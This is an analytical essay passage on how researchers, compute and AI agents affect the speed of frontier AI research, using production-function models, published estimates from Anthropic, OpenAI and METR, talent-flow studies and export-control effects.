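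For emergencies, the government could create a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearances. They would keep their ordinary jobs, train together and serve for short periods when needed. The law would protect their jobs as it does those of military reservists. This would remove the long wait for a clearance, but the citizenship rule would still exclude many of the best candidates.

An allied project could admit citizens of countries such as Britain and Canada if the governments agreed to accept one another's security checks. Including DeepMind's staff in London would help, and a shared project might seem less like an instrument of one government. The gain in the United States would be limited, though, because China is the largest source of foreign researchers there, and an alliance of Western democracies would not help admit those who are still Chinese citizens.

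## How much researchers matter when AI does the research

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a lab speeds up or slows down when researchers join or leave it:

*R = L^a × C^(1 − a)*

*R* is research speed, *L* is effective research labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. A lab needs both people to devise experiments worth running and chips to run them.

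### The cost of losing a tenth of the labour

Suppose a small group supplies half of a lab's *L* and a rival hires a fifth of that group, so *L* falls by 10 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, *R* falls by about 5 per cent, and research that would have taken a year takes about 20 days longer. If the two labs were equally fast before and the recruits contribute as much at the rival, the rival becomes about 11 per cent faster than the lab it hired from.

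Doubling compute (*C*) would raise research speed (*R*) by 41 per cent. The lab that lost researchers could therefore regain its old speed with 11 per cent more compute, if it could buy the chips.

Nobody has measured *a* directly, and published guesses differ. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.55, a value from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7, which is about labour's share of all American spending on research and development. AI labs spend an unusually large share of their budgets on chips, so 0.7 is probably too high for them.

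| *a* | Fall in *R* if *L* falls 10% | Rise in *R* if *C* doubles | Extra compute needed to replace the lost labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 41% | 11% |
| 0.55 | 5.6% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 7.1% | 23% | 28% |

### Substitutes and complements

The formula assumes that a lab can always make up for lost people with more chips, though each further loss takes more chips to offset. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will increase its compute per researcher by σ per cent. The formula sets σ at 1. A higher σ means that chips replace people more easily, while a σ close to 0 means that the lab needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs drivers and lorries.

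In the extreme case where only chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, losing some researchers may not slow its research. For example, a lab's researchers might design 120 experiments a month when its chips can run only 100. If a tenth of the researchers left, the rest could still design 108, and the lab would run 100 as before.

A more general formula covers every value of σ: *R = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)*, where *r* is (σ − 1)/σ. In the table, *a* is 0.5, the lab starts with *L* and *C* both equal to 1, and AI is assumed to multiply *L* by ten while *C* stays the same.

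| σ | Fall in *R* if the lab loses 10% of *L* at the start | *R* after *L* grows tenfold | Fall in *R* if it then loses 10% of *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 1.2 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 3.2 | 5.1% |
| 2.58 | 5.1% | 4.6 | 8.1% |

σ hardly affects how much losing a few researchers harms a lab with a balanced supply of people and chips, but it matters a great deal once labour has become plentiful.

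In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's compute per employee with its pay relative to the cost of renting chips. The labs bought far more compute as it became much cheaper relative to staff. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that chips easily replace people.

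Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. An experiment close to the size of the newest model needs more compute every year, so a lab can own many more chips and still run no more of these experiments. When they counted experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that people and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

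The data are too limited to choose between the two results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every lab in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

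Neither version of the formula accounts for people who choose what everyone else works on. Suppose 60% of a lab's experiments test worthwhile ideas. If the two people with the best judgement leave and the share falls to 40%, the lab loses a third of its useful research, even though it has almost as many staff. A shortage of chips makes this worse, because the lab can't run more experiments to compensate for choosing badly.

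### What hiring patterns predict

If talent matters, companies that hire it well should do better afterwards. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses career records to follow AI workers who moved between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It builds separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and scores each company with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires many people from other companies with high scores.

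When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value, roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, was about 2.3 per cent higher the following year. This estimate controls for the company's assets and its numbers of AI workers and other staff. The researchers also compared companies whose rank jumped with similar companies whose rank did not. The two groups' values had followed similar paths before the jump, but afterwards the companies that had jumped were worth about 10 per cent more (*p* = 0.036).

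Hiring patterns predict what investors will pay, but the study does not establish that hiring caused investors to pay more. A company with improving prospects attracts both staff and investors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that earnings also rose is weaker.

The study is also far removed from frontier research. It counts a job as AI-related if the description contains any of 213 terms, and its ten most central US companies include Walmart and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in those years, and the study leaves out the Chinese market.

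Its findings on turnover are more relevant to labs that compete for staff. The top tenth of companies took 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. But the companies in that top tenth often changed from year to year. In the United States, 73 per cent of the companies at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 90 per cent in the networks for other kinds of worker. An advantage in attracting AI talent seems fairly easy to lose, which fits what happened to Google DeepMind.

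### How much of the research AI already does

AI systems now supply part of *L*. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). All the tasks Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

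If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads needed no supervision and people moved to the remaining work, *L* would rise by 35 per cent. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Greenblatt warns in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* that AI doing 90 per cent of the work could be worth far less than every employee working ten times as fast.

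OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. An earlier report with the same title, published in September 2026, describes an AI classifier that judged the outcomes of tasks researchers had given to coding agents. The company left out unclear cases.

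Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and least often at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents can do 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which would explain some of the improvement.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.67. The two answers also imply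 that *a* is about 0.41, the value at which, in the formula, a 40 per cent loss of labour slows research as much as a 30 per cent loss of compute. Answers to a hypothetical question are not very reliable, but these come from people who use both inputs every day.

Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying scores for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing data, and surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. An index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

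The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff gave a much higher figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

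The following table compares these estimates, with *a* at 0.5 and *C* unchanged.

| Evidence | *L* multiplied by | *R* multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| OpenAI staff would give up 40% of their team | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Anthropic's speed has doubled, with 80% of the increase due to AI | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff say they are 12 times as productive | 12 | 3.5 |

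METR's estimate is the most useful of these because it concerns the models that the research produced. But it may overstate AI's effect by including some of the effect of extra chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that compute for experiments is a separate input, and that labs have a strong incentive to buy more of it when their researchers become more productive. In the formula, doubling *R* takes four times the labour if *C* is fixed, but only twice as much if *C* doubles too.

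With this adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He infers Anthropic's extra compute from its incentives, and outsiders can't easily check this inference because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

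In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that full disclosure might give others a roadmap. Anthropic can leave such details out of a report, but an employee who resigns will still remember them. If a single recruit showed a rival how to use its own agents better and raised the rival's *L* by a tenth, that recruit would be worth as much to the rival as everyone it hired in the first example.

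### Why AI could make people matter less or more

How AI changes the harm from losing researchers depends on whether it can do their work. Suppose it can and already supplies half of *L*. Departures that once removed 10 per cent of *L* now remove only 5 per cent, and *R* falls by 2.5 per cent. If AI supplies nine-tenths of *L*, the same departures reduce *R* by only 0.5 per cent.

Now suppose AI can do everything except decide which ideas to pursue. In the first example, a small group supplied half of *L*. Perhaps its members supplied 80 per cent of the lab's judgement and 20 per cent of its other work, such as coding, and the two counted equally. Once AI makes the other work plentiful, only judgement limits the lab, so the group's share of *L* rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A rival that hires a fifth of the group now removes 16 per cent of *L*.

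| Role of AI | Fall in *L* | Fall in *R* |
|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 10% | 5.1% |
| AI can replace anyone and supplies half of *L* | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI can replace anyone and supplies nine-tenths of *L* | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI does everything except choose ideas | 16% | 8.3% |

The last row is closest to how OpenAI described its research in 2026. In its September report, OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and found that agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. Infobae reported that pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, credited people with every central idea they named.

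But AI's role in choosing ideas is growing. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme for the year, but it may be good practice for it.

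*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how the importance of researchers changes as AI does more of the research. It treats research as a set of tasks that all have to go well, and assumes that the share only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If so, people with good research judgement could become more valuable for a few years and then much less so. That would help explain why Meta offered so much for people who might leave within two years. It would also make slow talent policies, such as training more doctoral students, less useful in the competition between states than they now seem.

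### Chips as another explanation for the American lead

More researchers who publish at leading AI conferences now work in China than in the United States, but American labs still have the best models. One explanation is that the most important American researchers don't publish. Another is that American labs have more chips.

Suppose an American and a Chinese lab have the same *L*, but the American one has five times as much compute for experiments. With *a* at 0.5, the American lab works 2.2 times as fast. The Chinese lab would need five times as much labour to catch up, far more than it could get by hiring a few star researchers.

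The advantage would grow as AI took over research, because AI workers also run on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calculates their number by multiplying the compute available to run AI by the quality of the algorithms, then dividing by the compute each AI worker needs. If both labs used only AI labour and had equally good algorithms, five times the chips would give five times the *L* as well as five times the *C*. The American lab would then be five times as fast, and China's large supply of engineers would matter little.

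The United States tries to preserve this advantage, most recently through the November 2026 export rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese firms. If the rule left a Chinese lab with a third less compute than it would otherwise have had, *R* would be 18 per cent lower, more than three times the loss from the departures in the first example. The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect.

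Slower growth in compute could matter just as much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Halving the growth of compute slows the growth in task length by about 45 per cent when the calculation includes researchers' labour, compared with 50 per cent when it doesn't. The model assumes that compute for experiments and for training grow at similar rates.

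Still, two cases suggest that chips don't explain everything. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model in January 2025 despite the export controls, partly making up for having fewer chips with a method for compressing what a model stores in memory. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users even though the company had plenty of chips and money. Chips probably explain more of the gap between American and Chinese labs, while researchers probably explain more of the differences among American labs, since those labs can all buy advanced chips.

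Chips and talent are also hard to separate, because compute makes researchers more productive. In the example with human researchers, one more person adds 2.2 times as much research speed at the American lab as at the Chinese one. The American lab can therefore justify higher pay, and researchers who care mainly about results have a reason to go there. Part of the American advantage in attracting researchers may come from its advantage in chips, in which case export controls would also affect where people choose to work.

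### Access to the best internal models

A lab's staff can use models that nobody outside it can. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's recent speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Staff said the best one made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. In a poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

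Labs also let researchers use these models on a scale that few other employers could afford. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million a year. Providing this costs OpenAI less, but a university would have to pay full price for the same amount of use and would still get a weaker model.

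Access to excellent internal models gives researchers a reason to stay at a frontier lab, but less reason to prefer one frontier lab to another. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still has an excellent internal model to work with, while one who moves to a university, a small start-up or a Chinese company with too few chips probably becomes less productive. A national AI project would also have trouble recruiting researchers unless the labs gave it their newest models.

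There is no direct evidence yet that access affects where people work. Researchers who have publicly explained their moves have mostly mentioned colleagues, values, pay, research freedom or the chance to run something themselves. In its survey, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, but did not ask whether they would turn down a better-paid job elsewhere. For foreign staff in the United States, access has also been less secure since the government's order to Anthropic in June 2026.
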